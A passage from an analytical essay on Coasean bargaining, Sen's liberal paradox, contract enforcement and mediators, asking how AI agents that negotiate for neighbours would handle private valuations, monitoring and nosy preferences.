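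Suppose now that Bob has his money back, and that Alice wants £60 to give up a right she would pay only £30 to acquire. If she starts with the right, Bob's £50 is too little and she plays, but if he starts with it, her £30 is too little and the night is quiet. Whoever starts with the right keeps it, and both results are efficient because there is no deal that Alice and Bob would both accept.

Such gaps are common. Medema and Zerbe (1998) report in *The Coase Theorem* that people's asking prices for environmental goods are between two and nineteen times what they would pay for them. One reason is that a budget limits what people can pay but not what they can ask. People also ask for more when a thing has no close substitute, and they tend to feel a loss more than an equal gain. Economists use the term "endowment effect" for the extra value people place on something because they own it. The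 *Appendix* to Medema's survey cites a finding that this effect appears only when owners can refuse to sell, not when others may take the right and pay compensation. A mediator cannot force anyone to sell, so it will probably encounter the effect often.

People may also feel they own a right that the law gives to someone else. Medema and Zerbe describe a study of Shasta County, California, where the law made cattle owners liable for damage by straying animals in one half of the county but not the other. Cattle owners took responsibility in both halves because local custom required it. Similarly, an assistant that started from the letter of the law might ask Bob to pay for quiet that everybody in the street already considers his.

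The original bargain can also go wrong if it affects a third neighbour, Carol, who isn't party to it. Say she plays bass with Alice at night, which is worth £25 to her. The music is then worth £55 in all, more than the £50 that quiet is worth to Bob. If Alice sells her right to Bob for £40, both gain, but Carol loses £25 and the three are £5 worse off in total. The deal is therefore a Pareto improvement for Alice and Bob, but not for all three. If Carol had taken part, she could have paid Alice enough to turn Bob down.

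Inviting everybody creates other difficulties. Suppose Carol dislikes the drums instead, and quiet is worth £25 each to her and Bob. Neither can buy it alone, and each has a reason to free ride by understating how much they mind, so that the other pays most of the price. Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen showed in 1981 that agreements among three parties can also be unstable, even when bargaining costs nothing. In their example, which Medema sets out, two factories have the right to pollute a third firm. All three could make $40,000 by cooperating, while the possible pairs could make $15,000, $31,000 and $36,000. To stop any pair from leaving, the agreement would have to give each pair at least what it could make by itself. Those amounts add up to $82,000 and count every firm twice, so the three firms would need $41,000, which is $1,000 more than they can make together. Whatever they agree,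 some pair can do better by leaving, and the offers may go round in a circle, much like the rankings in Sen's theorem. Coase replied that the firms could stop this by signing binding contracts.

### What a perfect mediator cannot do

The bargain between Alice and Bob seemed easy because the reader knew both their valuations. Suppose Alice has the right to drum, which is worth £30 to her, and quiet is worth £50 to Bob, but neither knows the other's figure. She may hold out for £48, and he may insist that he can't go above £33. If both exaggerate, they miss a deal that would help them both.

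It might seem that a mediator whom they both trust could ask each of them for the true figure in confidence. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this cannot work in general. They considered one buyer and one seller of a single object, each with a private valuation that reveals nothing about the other's. They asked for a procedure with four properties:

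1. Each side expects to do at least as well by taking part as by walking away.
2. Neither side expects to gain by misreporting its valuation if the other is honest.
3. The procedure needs no money from outside.
4. The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

If it is uncertain beforehand which side values the object more, the theorem rules out any procedure with all four properties, however clever the mediator.

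If Bob's payment rises with the valuation he reports, he has a reason to report a low one. The mediator can fix this by charging him Alice's figure, £30, whenever his own is higher. His report then affects only whether the trade takes place, so he gains nothing by lying. For the same reason, the mediator should pay Alice Bob's figure, £50. Both now tell the truth and the trade goes ahead, but Bob pays £30 and Alice receives £50, so somebody else has to provide the missing £20. As *Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains, a procedure that gets honest reports has to reward each side according to its own private valuation. Here each side's reward is £20, but the trade creates only £20 in total.

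A mediator without a subsidy therefore has to let some good trades fail. For example, if each valuation is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, the best possible procedure allows a trade only when the buyer's valuation is at least £25 above the seller's. Alice's and Bob's valuations are only £20 apart, so they would get no deal.

Efficient bargaining is still possible in some cases. If everybody knows that drumming is worth less than £40 to Alice and quiet is worth more than £40 to Bob, the mediator can propose £40. Myerson and Satterthwaite also assumed that the value of money to a person doesn't depend on what else they have. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* drops that assumption and finds natural examples in which efficient trade is possible. But private information usually helps whoever starts with the right. Medema cites a proof by Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page that, when valuations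 are private, even the most efficient result leans towards the right-holder. Alice would drum too much if she held the right and too little if Bob held it.

An AI assistant might avoid the problem in a way Myerson and Satterthwaite had no reason to consider, because it may know both valuations without asking. Bob has complained to it about the drums at two in the morning, and Alice has told it she is thinking of giving them up. It could then propose a price that suits both. But once Bob realises that his complaints affect what he pays, he will complain less, or complain to somebody else. The assistant would also be using what each of them said in private to set the terms between them. Coase's argument doesn't determine which price between £30 and £50 to choose, so the assistant would be deciding how to split the gain between two people it works for.

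### Agents that bargain all day

The case for AI bargaining is that most deals fail because negotiating takes too much time and effort, rather than because people lie strategically. Few people would spend an afternoon negotiating over a leaf blower, for example. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that everybody has a personal AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates with other people's agents in the background. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

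In one of Krier's examples, a family whose child has asthma lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's agent announces a high price for diesel fumes, and each truck's agent works out whether to pay it or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach hospital, the agents drop the price to zero or below. Other agents account for their owner's willingness to tolerate loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday. A developer who wants to construct an ugly building has to find a price that every homeowner nearby will accept. Krier thinks deals like these could replace many blunt rules, such as a ban on all cars at certain hours.

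Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, make a more cautious case about markets for goods, homes and jobs. They observe that AI agents may come to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance very cheaply. An agent can also hold many negotiations at once and start them far in advance. It may even help people discover what they want. A house-hunter's agent, for instance, might notice that its client keeps choosing places near parks. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, has taken up the idea too, asserting in a February 2026 programme thesis that AI is "collapsing" Coasean transaction costs.

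These agents would address most of the transaction costs Coase listed, and they would have helped with the painted houses, where neither neighbour knows that a deal is possible. They would help less with private valuations. Krier suggests that cryptography could let agents negotiate without exposing their owners' data, but Bob could still give a false figure. Agents may even make haggling worse. Shahidi and colleagues note that people in standard bargaining models want to finish because their time is scarce, whereas an agent can hold out as long as it has computing power.

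Holdouts are homeowners who demand an absurd price because the developer needs everybody's agreement. Krier's first remedy is a club in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single offer. Krier argues that nobody gains by inflating their figure, because everybody gets the same price. But if every homeowner must agree to that price, the highest entry sets it, and whoever made that entry can gain by raising it as long as the developer still pays. Krier's second remedy is a recurring tax on whatever price a person claims. That would discourage bluffing, but it would also charge people who sincerely don't want to sell and who previously kept their rights for free.

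Krier concedes that cheap bargaining cannot settle whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Krier calls this "a constitutional choice, not a technicality", to be made through democratic politics. Krier also concedes that wealth matters, since a poor farmer who needs cash may sell a rich factory the right to pollute. Endowment effects would remain unless the agents corrected for them, and Krier leaves open whether people would want that. For matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would give everybody an equal vote instead of letting them bid.

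Krier also says that some things cannot have a price, but the examples are weapons and engineered diseases that could kill enormous numbers of people, and Krier draws no such line around personal matters. In another of the essay's examples, a health insurer's agent looks at what a customer eats and offers a lower premium if the customer's own agent will discourage them from buying sugar. What a person eats is at least as private as what they read, so this trade involves the kind of right that Sen had in mind.

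### What friction is good for

Some transaction costs may be useful, although Krier treats them as waste. One reader who replied to the essay on the Cosmos Institute website argued that overcoming a cost can signal what people really want. If Bob walks round to Alice's house and has an awkward conversation about her drums, she learns that he minds a good deal. Suppose he would pay £5 to avoid the embarrassment. He will visit if he expects to gain £10 from a deal, but not if he expects to gain £2. If his assistant can ask for free, he may as well have it ask about her drums, her guests and her cooking smells, and Alice can no longer tell which of them bothers him.

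Shahidi and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring. When writing a tailored application takes almost no effort with AI, employers receive more applications than they can sensibly read, and a careful letter no longer shows that the applicant cares about the job. The researchers expect platforms to bring back some barriers, such as fees for posting.

Friction also protects people from requests they would rather not receive. An insurer today has little reason to buy its customers' right to eat sweets, because checking would cost too much. If agents made checking cheap, the insurer could make the offer, and customers could refuse and keep paying the old premium until enough others had accepted. The people with the healthiest diets would accept first, and the insurer would then assume the worst about everyone else and raise their premiums. A customer who refused only because they dislike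 being watched would have to pay extra for privacy they used to have for free.

Threats also become easier to make. In 1964 the economist Stanislaw Wellisz joked that Coase's world would let people profit from any activity if it was "sufficiently annoying to someone else". Someone with the right to drum but no interest in drumming could buy a drum kit just to be paid not to play it. Medema notes that free communication may even make agreement less likely, because people can use it to make threats as easily as offers. He also describes what some economists call voluntary transaction costs, which are obstacles that people create to block a bargain that would harm them. For example, Alice might never give Bob her phone number. The theory treats this as an obstacle to efficiency, but it protects Alice, and she loses that protection if her AI assistant always answers Bob's.

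None of this shows that the present amount of friction is right. An awkward conversation filters out shy people as well as people with trivial complaints, and it favours neighbours who have time to spare and speak the language well. It would also have kept Alice and Bob from finding a paint deal they both prefer. Some friction benefits only the companies that create it. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published response to Shahidi and colleagues, Rothschild warns that large platforms may restrict communication between agents to keep their customers. *The Agentic Economy* (2026), which Rothschild co-wrote, argues that who gains from AI agents will depend on how their communication is designed.

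The better lesson from the argument for friction is that making a request should carry some burden, such as a small fee or a limit on how often Bob may ask, even if finding the other party and drafting the terms are free. A fee would be harder on poor people, though. Some people also enjoy the effort. In slides on their work, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) mention Kurt Vonnegut's essay about enjoying a trip to buy envelopes. Neighbours who discuss the drums in person may get something from the conversation that a settlement between their agents would not give them.

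The risk also depends on how much an agent does. Rothschild distinguishes agents that assist with a task from agents that complete a transaction, where misunderstanding what the person wants can do much more harm. If Alice's assistant wrongly tells her that she would be happy to stop drumming for £40, she can ignore it, but if it has already made that deal with Bob, she has to get out of an agreement.

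## Whether the agreement can be enforced

Suppose Alice has agreed to paint her house red and Bob has agreed to paint his yellow, which gives each of them a score of 3. If Bob paints first, Alice can then paint her house blue, which raises her score to 4 and lowers Bob's to 1. Bob would face the same temptation if Alice went first. Knowing this, they may decide not to sign without some protection.

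### How large a penalty has to be

So far the neighbours' scores have shown only the order of their preferences. Working out the size of a penalty takes more than that, so suppose that every point is worth £100 to each neighbour. Let p be the probability that a breach comes to light and F the fine for it, measured in points. If Bob keeps his word, Alice gets 3 by keeping hers and 4 − pF on average by breaking it. She will keep it if

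3 > 4 − pF, or pF > 1.

If Bob breaks his word, Alice gets 1 by keeping hers and 2 − pF by breaking it, so the same condition applies. An expected penalty of more than one point therefore makes keeping the agreement her better choice, whatever she thinks Bob will do. Everybody in the street can see a blue house, so p is close to 1 and a fine of slightly more than £100 is enough. If only one breach in a hundred were detected, the fine would have to exceed £10,000.

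The neighbours may not need a fine if they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose they repaint every five years and agree to keep choosing red and yellow until somebody cheats, after which both go back to their favourite colours for good. Let d be the weight each gives to the next round compared with this one. Cheating gains a point now and loses a point in every later round, because the score falls from 3 to 2. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

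d + d² + d³ + … ≥ 1.

The sum on the left equals d/(1 − d), so the condition is d ≥ 1/2. Each neighbour has to care about the next round at least half as much as about this one.

The weight d also depends on whether there will be a next round. If Alice would give the next round a weight of 0.8 if it were sure to happen, but there is an even chance that one of them will have moved away by then, d is only 0.4 and she will cheat. It is worse if both know which round is the last, because nothing deters cheating in that round. Good behaviour in the round before it then earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

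Prude's promise to read the book is much harder to enforce, because Prude can sit with the book open and think about something else. If Lewd keeps the other half of the bargain, no one reads, which is Prude's favourite outcome. Lewd can cheat too, by secretly buying another copy. With p near zero, no realistic fine will deter cheating. Repeating the bargain doesn't help much either. If Lewd discovers a fraction q of Prude's pretences, the smallest weight on the future that keeps Prude honest rises from 1/2 to 1/(1 + q). That weight is 0.8 if Lewd discovers one pretence in four. If Lewd never discovers any, even the most patient Prude has no reason to read.

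### Sen's policeman

Sen discussed the contract solution in *Liberty and Social Choice* (1983) and *Minimal Liberty* (1992). Among other doubts, he questioned whether people like Prude and Lewd would want such a contract. Lewd may enjoy the thought of Prude reading the book and still prefer to let Prude decide what to read, so Lewd's ranking of the outcomes doesn't determine what Lewd would sign. Sen's 1996 rejoinder added that the paradox raises concerns relevant to how people form their preferences when their lives are interdependent.

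If they sign, somebody has to check that they keep to the terms. Sen imagined a policeman visiting Prude to ask about the reading. The contract was supposed to reconcile the Pareto principle with Prude's liberty in a private matter, but enforcing it would mean police checking on what Prude reads at home.

Criminal law has a similar problem. *Commercial Sex and the Rights of the Person* (1979) notes that laws against private, consensual conduct need costly forms of enforcement because there is no complaining victim or witness. Under a contract, Lewd will gladly report Prude for breaking it, but there is still no witness.

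In *Lewd and Prude*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Holbo (2009) calls Sen's argument "really bad" because liberalism leaves people free to make silly agreements, and Lewd and Prude have made one. A commenter called dsquared replied that the state would have to enforce the deal. If Lewd read the book a week later, a court would order Lewd to pay Prude, and if Lewd refused, the state would resort to prison. Another commenter thought the story made sense only as an agreement between friends, because no liberal state would enforce a contract about what someone reads.

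Both sides have a point, because allowing an agreement is different from enforcing it. *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market* (Basu, 2007) describes a principle, widely accepted by economists, that the government should not stop adults from voluntarily agreeing to an exchange that harms nobody else. Basu thinks the principle is full of ambiguities, starting with the word "voluntary". Even taken at face value, it only requires the government to leave Prude and Lewd alone, and doesn't entitle either of them to the government's help when the other cheats.

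### A promise nobody would pay for

The economist Anthony de Jasay replies to Sen in a chapter of his *Justice and Its Surroundings* written with the philosopher Hartmut Kliemt. They argue that Sen's policeman would have nothing to do, because Prude and Lewd would never make the contract. Nobody gives anything of value for a promise they can't check. Close friends might trust each other's word about such things, but friends don't normally trade in them. They conclude that Prude's liberty is safe without any special protection, and complain that Sen posed the conflict in terms of things "that simply cannot be contracted for".

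People can trade promises that they can check. De Jasay and Kliemt consider the objection that if Alice keeps her word only because she fears a fine, the result may not look freely chosen. They answer that the penalty was part of the option she chose, since she preferred red and yellow with a penalty for cheating to blue and green without one. That seems right for the painted houses, where the penalty makes Bob willing to sign.

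They are less convincing about people who don't want to bargain at all. They argue that if "preference" covers everything that moves a person to choose, including respect for other people's choices, then someone who prefers the outcome of a deal must also want the deal. If the word covers only narrower satisfactions, a person may turn the deal down for other reasons, but then liberty takes precedence. This works in theory, but an assistant that has inferred Alice's ranking from her complaints about green paint has learned about her narrower satisfactions and very little about whether she would accept a trade. Sen's distinction therefore matters for the assistant even if a careful definition of "preference" would remove it.

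De Jasay and Kliemt also point out that people can protect a bargain without the state. The gain from a deal can pay for insurance against cheating or reward people for taking the risk. People can build a reputation for keeping their word and avoid dealing with strangers when performance is hard to judge. They can also arrange for both sides to perform at the same time.

Alice and Bob could use that last method. Suppose each house has four walls, each wall accounts for a quarter of the score, and every Saturday both neighbours paint one wall. If Alice paints a wall blue, she gains a quarter of a point on that wall, and Bob goes back to green for the rest. The most she can gain by cheating is now £25, on the last wall, so an expected penalty slightly above that is enough to deter her, and embarrassment in front of the neighbours might be a large enough penalty.

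Whether people make a contract then depends on what it costs to enforce. De Jasay and Kliemt accept this, since they regard costs as "grassroots arguments against an outcome". But their defence of Prude's liberty relies on a cost that can change. In 1996, when Sen replied to the symposium in which their essay appeared, nobody could cheaply tell whether a person alone in a room was reading. An e-reader can now record every page turn, and a camera can follow a reader's eyes. If Lewd can check that the promise is kept, it may be worth paying for, and Sen's policeman could enforce it.

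### What courts do with such promises

A court can decide that an arrangement is not a contract. In *Balfour v Balfour* (1919), the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce a husband's promise to pay his wife a monthly allowance. One of the judges said that the King's officers do not seek admission to people's homes over such promises. A deal between Prude and Lewd might well fail for the same reason. A signed agreement about the outside of two houses would have a better chance of being enforced. Property deeds in many housing developments already restrict the colours that owners may use.

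Courts also refuse to enforce some agreements, such as an agreement to sell a vote, on grounds of public policy. The law can withhold enforcement without banning an arrangement. In the United Kingdom, for example, people may make a surrogacy agreement, but neither side can enforce it. This treatment suits a promise about private life fairly well, since Prude and Lewd may keep their bargain if they like, but neither can use the law to hold the other to it.

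If a court accepts a contract, it must choose a remedy. Traditionally, it can award money damages or order the person to keep the promise, whether it was to do something or not to do it. *Contract Remedies and Inalienable Rights* (Barnett, 2009) describes both remedies and assesses the choice with a theory on which contractual obligations depend on the parties' more fundamental entitlements. On such a theory, a judge asked to make Prude read has to consider whether Prude could ever have given Lewd control over whether Prude reads. Common-law courts generally refuse to order people to perform personal services, and award damages for breach instead.

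Damages would work well for the houses. If Alice paints blue, Bob's score falls from 3 to 1, so she owes him 2 points, or £200. That leaves her with 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 she would get by keeping her word. Damages therefore deter her as long as Bob can expect to win in court more than half the time. They also let her break the agreement if her circumstances change enough. Suppose that after signing she inherits a collection of blue pottery, and a blue house beside a yellow one becomes worth 6 to her. She can paint blue, pay Bob 2 and still have 4, while Bob gets 1 + 2 = 3, as much as the agreement would have given him. If a court had ordered her to paint red, she would have had to pay Bob to release her, and he could have asked for more than 2.

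The difficulty is knowing whether Bob's loss is worth £200, since a blue house next door may not reduce the value of his own. Courts do sometimes award damages for disappointment. In a 1995 case about a swimming pool that was shallower than its owner had ordered, the House of Lords restored an award of £2,500 for loss of amenity, even though the shallower depth had not reduced the pool's value. An assistant's record of Bob's complaints could serve as evidence of his loss, unless he complained in order to create that evidence.

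The law also lets people take back some waivers. In the United States, workers aged 40 or older who sign away age discrimination claims in a severance agreement have at least seven days to revoke it, and the agreement does not take effect until that period ends. Under the European Union's data protection law, people may withdraw their consent to the use of their data at any time, though this does not make the earlier use unlawful.

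A revocable agreement can hold together if ending it releases both sides at once. If Alice could withdraw from her trade with Bob while he was still bound, she could wait until his house was yellow, withdraw, and paint hers blue, moving from 3 to 4. Suppose instead that anyone who withdraws must give notice, and both neighbours become free to repaint on the same day. Ignoring the cost of paint, Alice then moves from 3 to 2, so she gains nothing by withdrawing unless she has really changed her mind. This works for paint because people can cover it over, but it wouldn't work after Prude has read the book, because Prude can't unread it.

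### Letting a mediator hold the brush

Alice and Bob could avoid the problem of broken promises by each letting a mediator choose the colour and paint their house according to a public rule. If both delegate, the mediator paints the houses red and yellow. If only one does, it paints that person's house in their favourite colour. A neighbour who doesn't delegate paints as they please. The table shows Alice's score in every case.

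| | Bob delegates | Bob paints green | Bob paints yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice delegates | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Alice paints blue | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Alice paints red | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If Bob delegates, Alice gets 3 by delegating too, but only 2 by painting her house blue herself, because the mediator then paints Bob's house green. If Bob paints his own house, the mediator paints Alice's blue, so she does as well by delegating as by painting it blue herself. Painting red is worse than delegating in every column, so Alice should delegate. Bob's table has the same numbers, so he should too.

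The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied this kind of arrangement in the 2000s. Their mediator can act for people who hand it their choice but has no power over anyone else. In a mediated equilibrium, nobody would gain by changing their decision about whether to delegate or what to do if they don't. Blue and green was the only stable result of the neighbours' original game, and the mediator adds a better one.

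Part of the mediator's power comes from punishing people who refuse to delegate. When Alice refuses, it paints Bob's house green, which hurts her. Bob loses nothing, since he would have chosen green anyway, but in other games the punishment can also hurt the people who delegated. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a platform for restaurant bookings. If one customer insists on choosing a restaurant, a punishing mediator sends all the others there too, and most of them may not get a table.

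Their own design, the Pareto Mediator, drops the punishment. Everybody names the action they would take and says whether they want to delegate. The mediator works out how well each delegator would do if everyone took the action they named. It then picks the actions that give the delegators the highest total score without leaving any of them worse off than that. If Alice names blue, Bob names green and both delegate, the mediator changes their actions so that each scores 3 instead of 2. If only one of them delegates, it changes nothing. With two players, a delegator can't do worse than by taking the named action alone, because the mediator either changes nothing or makes a change that leaves no delegator worse off.

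That guarantee weakens when there are more people, as McAleer and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Carol, who lives opposite, would get 2 if nobody delegated. If Alice and Bob delegate without her, their new colours happen to please her and she gets 4. If she joins them, the mediator may find a plan with a higher total for all three that gives her only 3. That is still more than 2, as guaranteed, but she would have got 4 by staying out.

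McAleer and colleagues tested both kinds of mediator on simulated agents that learn by trial and error. In random games with two players and two actions each, the punishing mediator could do as well as theirs. It fell further behind as they added players or actions, and in games with many actions very few agents delegated to it. They also ran a restaurant game based on Yelp reviews, in which the mediator had only predicted ratings, not everything the agents cared about. When the mediator was wrong about what the agents wanted, they learned not to delegate, and did better than if a central planner had chosen for them. This is reassuring for people who book a restaurant every week, but Alice paints her house every five years, so she has little chance to learn from a mediator's mistakes.

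In the later paper *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator alongside the agents to achieve a high total reward while giving the agents a reason to delegate to it. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell instead let agents sign binding contracts to pay each other under stated conditions. They proved that a rich enough set of contracts leads to the highest total reward, provided that everybody can observe everything that happens, which is not the case in Prude's study.

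Delegating an agreement to a mediator enforces only the parts the mediator controls. The mediator can order the paint and send the painters, but if Alice can hire someone else the next day, she will again be tempted to break the agreement. It also can't carry out an agreement that Prude will read a book, because only Prude can do the reading.

### When checking becomes cheap

AI may make it much easier to find out whether people have kept their word. In the thesis for ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme, Obadia (2026) imagines agents that "cheaply mobilise, negotiate, and verify on our behalf". Each agent would hold its owner's private information, so no single AI would need to know everything. This is still a research goal, but if achieved, it would remove much of the difficulty that de Jasay and Kliemt relied on.

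Better checking lowers the required fine by raising p, the chance of detection. If Lewd could detect every pretence instead of one in a hundred, the fine could drop from above £10,000 to slightly above £100, and Prude would no longer have to be threatened with ruin.

But checks sometimes punish honest people by mistake. Let q now be the probability that a monitor reports someone who kept their word, and suppose the fines go to charity. An honest person gets 3 − qF on average and a cheat gets 4 − pF, so deterrence requires (p − q)F > 1. The deal is worth making only if an honest person also gets at least the 2 they would get without it, so qF can't exceed 1. Both conditions can hold only if q is less than half of p. Suppose a camera used to check whether Prude is reading reports 60% of pretences and 40% of honest readings. The fine would have to exceed 5 points, so an honest Prude would lose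 more than 2 points in fines on average, when the deal is worth only 1 point before fines.

Even an accurate monitor would intrude on Prude's privacy, though it would be cheaper and more discreet than Sen's policeman in the study. Allen, a law professor, distinguishes physical privacy, which is seclusion and solitude, from informational privacy, which includes secrecy and control over personal information. Cryptography can help protect informational privacy. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so Prude's e-reader might prove to Lewd that it had displayed every page for long enough without revealing when, or which pages Prude went back to. This would not protect Prude's physical privacy, because a device would still be monitoring the reading, and one that checked for attention would have to watch Prude's face.

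Prude might agree to this, and de Jasay and Kliemt would presumably see the monitoring as one more term of the contract. But easy monitoring would mostly help enforce agreements about things that other people cannot otherwise see, such as Prude and Lewd's bargain or the insurer's offer to customers who give up sugar. Alice and Bob never needed it, because a blue house is visible from the street.

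A mediator can often avoid the problem by choosing terms that people can check from outside. If Alice promises not to drum after ten at night, Bob can check with a sound meter in his bedroom that records only how loud his own room is. Lewd couldn't check on Prude with a meter in his own house, because nothing about Prude's reading can be detected from there.

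## Whether wishes about other people's private lives should count

If Alice cared only about her own walls and Bob only about his, both would prefer blue and green to red and yellow. They have a reason to trade only because each also cares about the color of the other's walls. A mediator that suggests red and yellow is therefore acting on their nosy preferences. Several philosophers and economists have argued that a fair decision should ignore such preferences. If that applies to trades as well, this trade brings no gain that the mediator should count.

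### Nosy and meddlesome wishes

A nosy preference can be very weak, such as a vague hope that a colleague will get married. In 1975 Julian Blau defined a stricter notion, the meddlesome preference, which is held by people who care more about another person's business than their own. He had no scale for how much people care, so he looked at whether one preference spans another in the same person's ranking.

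Suppose Alice has the right to decide between x and y and strictly prefers x, while Bob has the right to decide between z and w and prefers z. Alice is meddlesome if she ranks the four options w, x, y, z from best to worst. She may be indifferent between w and x, or between y and z, but not both. Her wish to overrule Bob, which puts w above z, then spans more of her ranking than her wish about her own affairs, which puts x above y.

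Both neighbours are meddlesome because, by their scores, each cares more about the colour of the other's house than about the colour of their own. When Alice's house is red, her score falls from 3 to 1 if Bob chooses green instead of yellow. When Bob's house is green, choosing blue instead of red for her own house raises her score only from 1 to 2. Bob's score falls from 4 to 2 if Alice chooses blue instead of red when his house is green. When her house is red, choosing green instead of yellow for his own raises his score only from 3 to 4.

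Suppose Alice still wanted Bob's house to be yellow but cared more about the colour of her own, so she scored (blue, green) 3 and (red, yellow) 2. She would be nosy but not meddlesome, and she would turn the trade down. Only a meddlesome neighbour would accept it. A mediator that refused to act on meddlesome wishes would therefore never suggest such a trade.

Such pairs of people may be rare. When two people each have one right, over separate pairs of outcomes, Sen's conflict arises only if both are meddlesome. Dougherty and Edward report Blau's count for this case in *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox*. Each person can rank four outcomes in 75 ways if ties are allowed, which makes 5,625 combinations for two people, and only 4 of them produce the conflict. But neighbours don't form their rankings at random. Blau's test also works less well in larger groups, because with three people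 a circle can arise even if nobody is meddlesome in his sense.

Dougherty and Edward also simulated groups choosing among 50 options, with each person decisive over one randomly chosen pair. The conditions conflicted in 1.5% of trials with 3 people and in 70.3% with 60. In the larger groups, most conflicts were between people's rights, because unanimous preferences were rare. Out of 1,225 pairs of options, 3 people agreed on an average of 432, while 41 people agreed on fewer than 4. If real groups are similar, a mediator serving more than a handful of people will find few deals that please everybody.

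### The argument for leaving them out

The argument against acting on the neighbours' wishes can be set out in four steps:

1. A person can have a preference without wanting it to count in a decision.
2. A fair decision gives no weight to wishes about other people's private lives.
3. Alice and Bob both prefer red and yellow only because they have such wishes.
4. Their shared preference is therefore no reason to bring red and yellow about.

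Sen drew the distinction in the first step in 1976. As Chang reports, Sen noted that the paradox disappears if even one person always prefers the outcome that respects everybody's rights and "wants that preference to count". Suzumura described a similar person, who wants their preferences to count only when they fit with what other people want in their own protected spheres. Alice may be like this, since she grumbles to her sister about green paint but would be mortified if anybody acted on it.

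The political philosopher Brian Barry argued that someone who thinks nobody should read indecent books is expressing a judgement rather than making a request. He found it "rather eccentric" to count that judgement when working out what is best for society.

For the second step, Chang draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who separated personal preferences, about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, about what other people get. A white applicant's support for excluding black students from a law school is a personal preference if he wants to improve his own chances of admission, and an external one if he despises them. Dworkin argued that if external preferences count, people's prospects depend on how much others like or respect them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving these preferences out denies equal concern to the people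 who hold them. Chang thinks neither side can win by appealing to equal counting alone, because each has already assumed which preferences ought to count. Chang excludes external preferences because they conflict with the impartial concern for everybody that makes adding up preferences attractive.

The exclusion is most convincing in a case that Chang takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A large majority is so prejudiced that it dislikes the mere presence of a small minority. If everyone's displeasure counts, the displeasure of a big enough majority can justify removing the minority. But the minority objects to being removed, whereas Alice and Bob would both welcome red and yellow.

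Chang's theory leaves external preferences out when satisfying them would make somebody worse off, and counts them when everybody gains. Kaplow and Shavell think it odd that a tiny difference can decide whether these preferences count. If one reform benefits everybody, one person by only a penny, and a second is identical except that this person loses a penny, Chang would count external preferences in favour of the first but not the second. Chang replies that the second reform makes somebody worse off to satisfy other people's wishes, however small the loss. The reply is a good one, but it creates a problem for an assistant that estimates rankings from people's complaints. Only Alice can say whether she would gain or lose overall from a deal that allows a red house, and a tiny error about how much she minds the house could lead the assistant to mistake a sacrifice for a mutual gain, or the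 reverse.

Barry also defended trades like the neighbours'. He held that liberalism protects a person's private sphere from "unwanted interference", not from that person's own decision to bargain with it. Sen himself wrote in 1992 that people should generally be able to trade rights of this kind. The second step of the argument is therefore plausible when wishes conflict, but the argument needs that step to hold when wishes agree.

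Jonathan Riley's version of Mill's liberalism narrows the Pareto principle rather than excluding any of people's wishes. The principle applies first to the choice of a code of rights for everybody, and then to what individuals choose in keeping with that code. If everyone does better under a code that lets households choose their own paint, unanimity supports the code, and nobody may override it just because two neighbours' rankings agree. This rules out an assistant that orders red and yellow paint by itself, but not a trade, provided the code lets people make one. Riley also separates a right from how its holder uses it, so Alice exercises her right whether she chooses red or blue.

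Mill may have been sympathetic to such agreements. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) finds in his work the connected ideas that people's interests differ from their preferences and that people should be free to do as they please unless they damage the interests of others. Mill extended that freedom to groups, so Alice and Bob could paint their houses as they agreed even if Carol disliked the result, as long as it didn't damage her interests.

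### What a filter would throw away

Suppose an assistant knows that both neighbours would accept red and yellow, but keeps quiet because it thinks poorly of their reasons. Chang argues that rejecting a unanimous improvement on such grounds fails to respect people's right to weigh their own values. Sen had objected that when personal rights and the Pareto principle conflict, Gibbard's solution always overrides the rights. Chang answers that each person has ranked their wish about the other above their wish about themselves, and that a liberal should let them.

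But an assistant can decline to help without telling people what is good for them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whom Chang quotes, points out that a person may have no claim on other people's help in satisfying a wish, even if satisfying it would benefit that person. For example, a friend who won't carry messages between two feuding neighbours isn't being paternalistic. The charge of paternalism has more force against an assistant that hides the possibility of a trade from people who ask about it, or that is the only party able to see one.

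A rule against all wishes about other people's private lives would also discard some of the best ones. *Liberalism and Individual Preferences* (Craven, 1982) treats liberalism as an attitude reflected in a person's own preferences. In a neighbour's personal affairs, a liberal prefers whatever the neighbour prefers. One such liberal likes yellow socks but would rather lose two teeth in a fight than see a neighbour who wants to wear green socks prevented from doing so. A filter based only on subject would remove this strong preference because it is about somebody else's socks.

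If Alice took Craven's view, she would rank green above yellow for Bob's house because Bob does. Blue and green would become her favourite outcome, so she would have no reason to trade, and nobody would have to ignore her wishes to prevent it. Craven proves that people can hold such liberal views about each other without contradiction, as long as each person's own views are coherent. But contradictions can arise if some people want to disagree. For example, if Alice wants whatever Bob wants, and Bob wants the opposite of whatever Alice wants, no pair of rankings satisfies them both.

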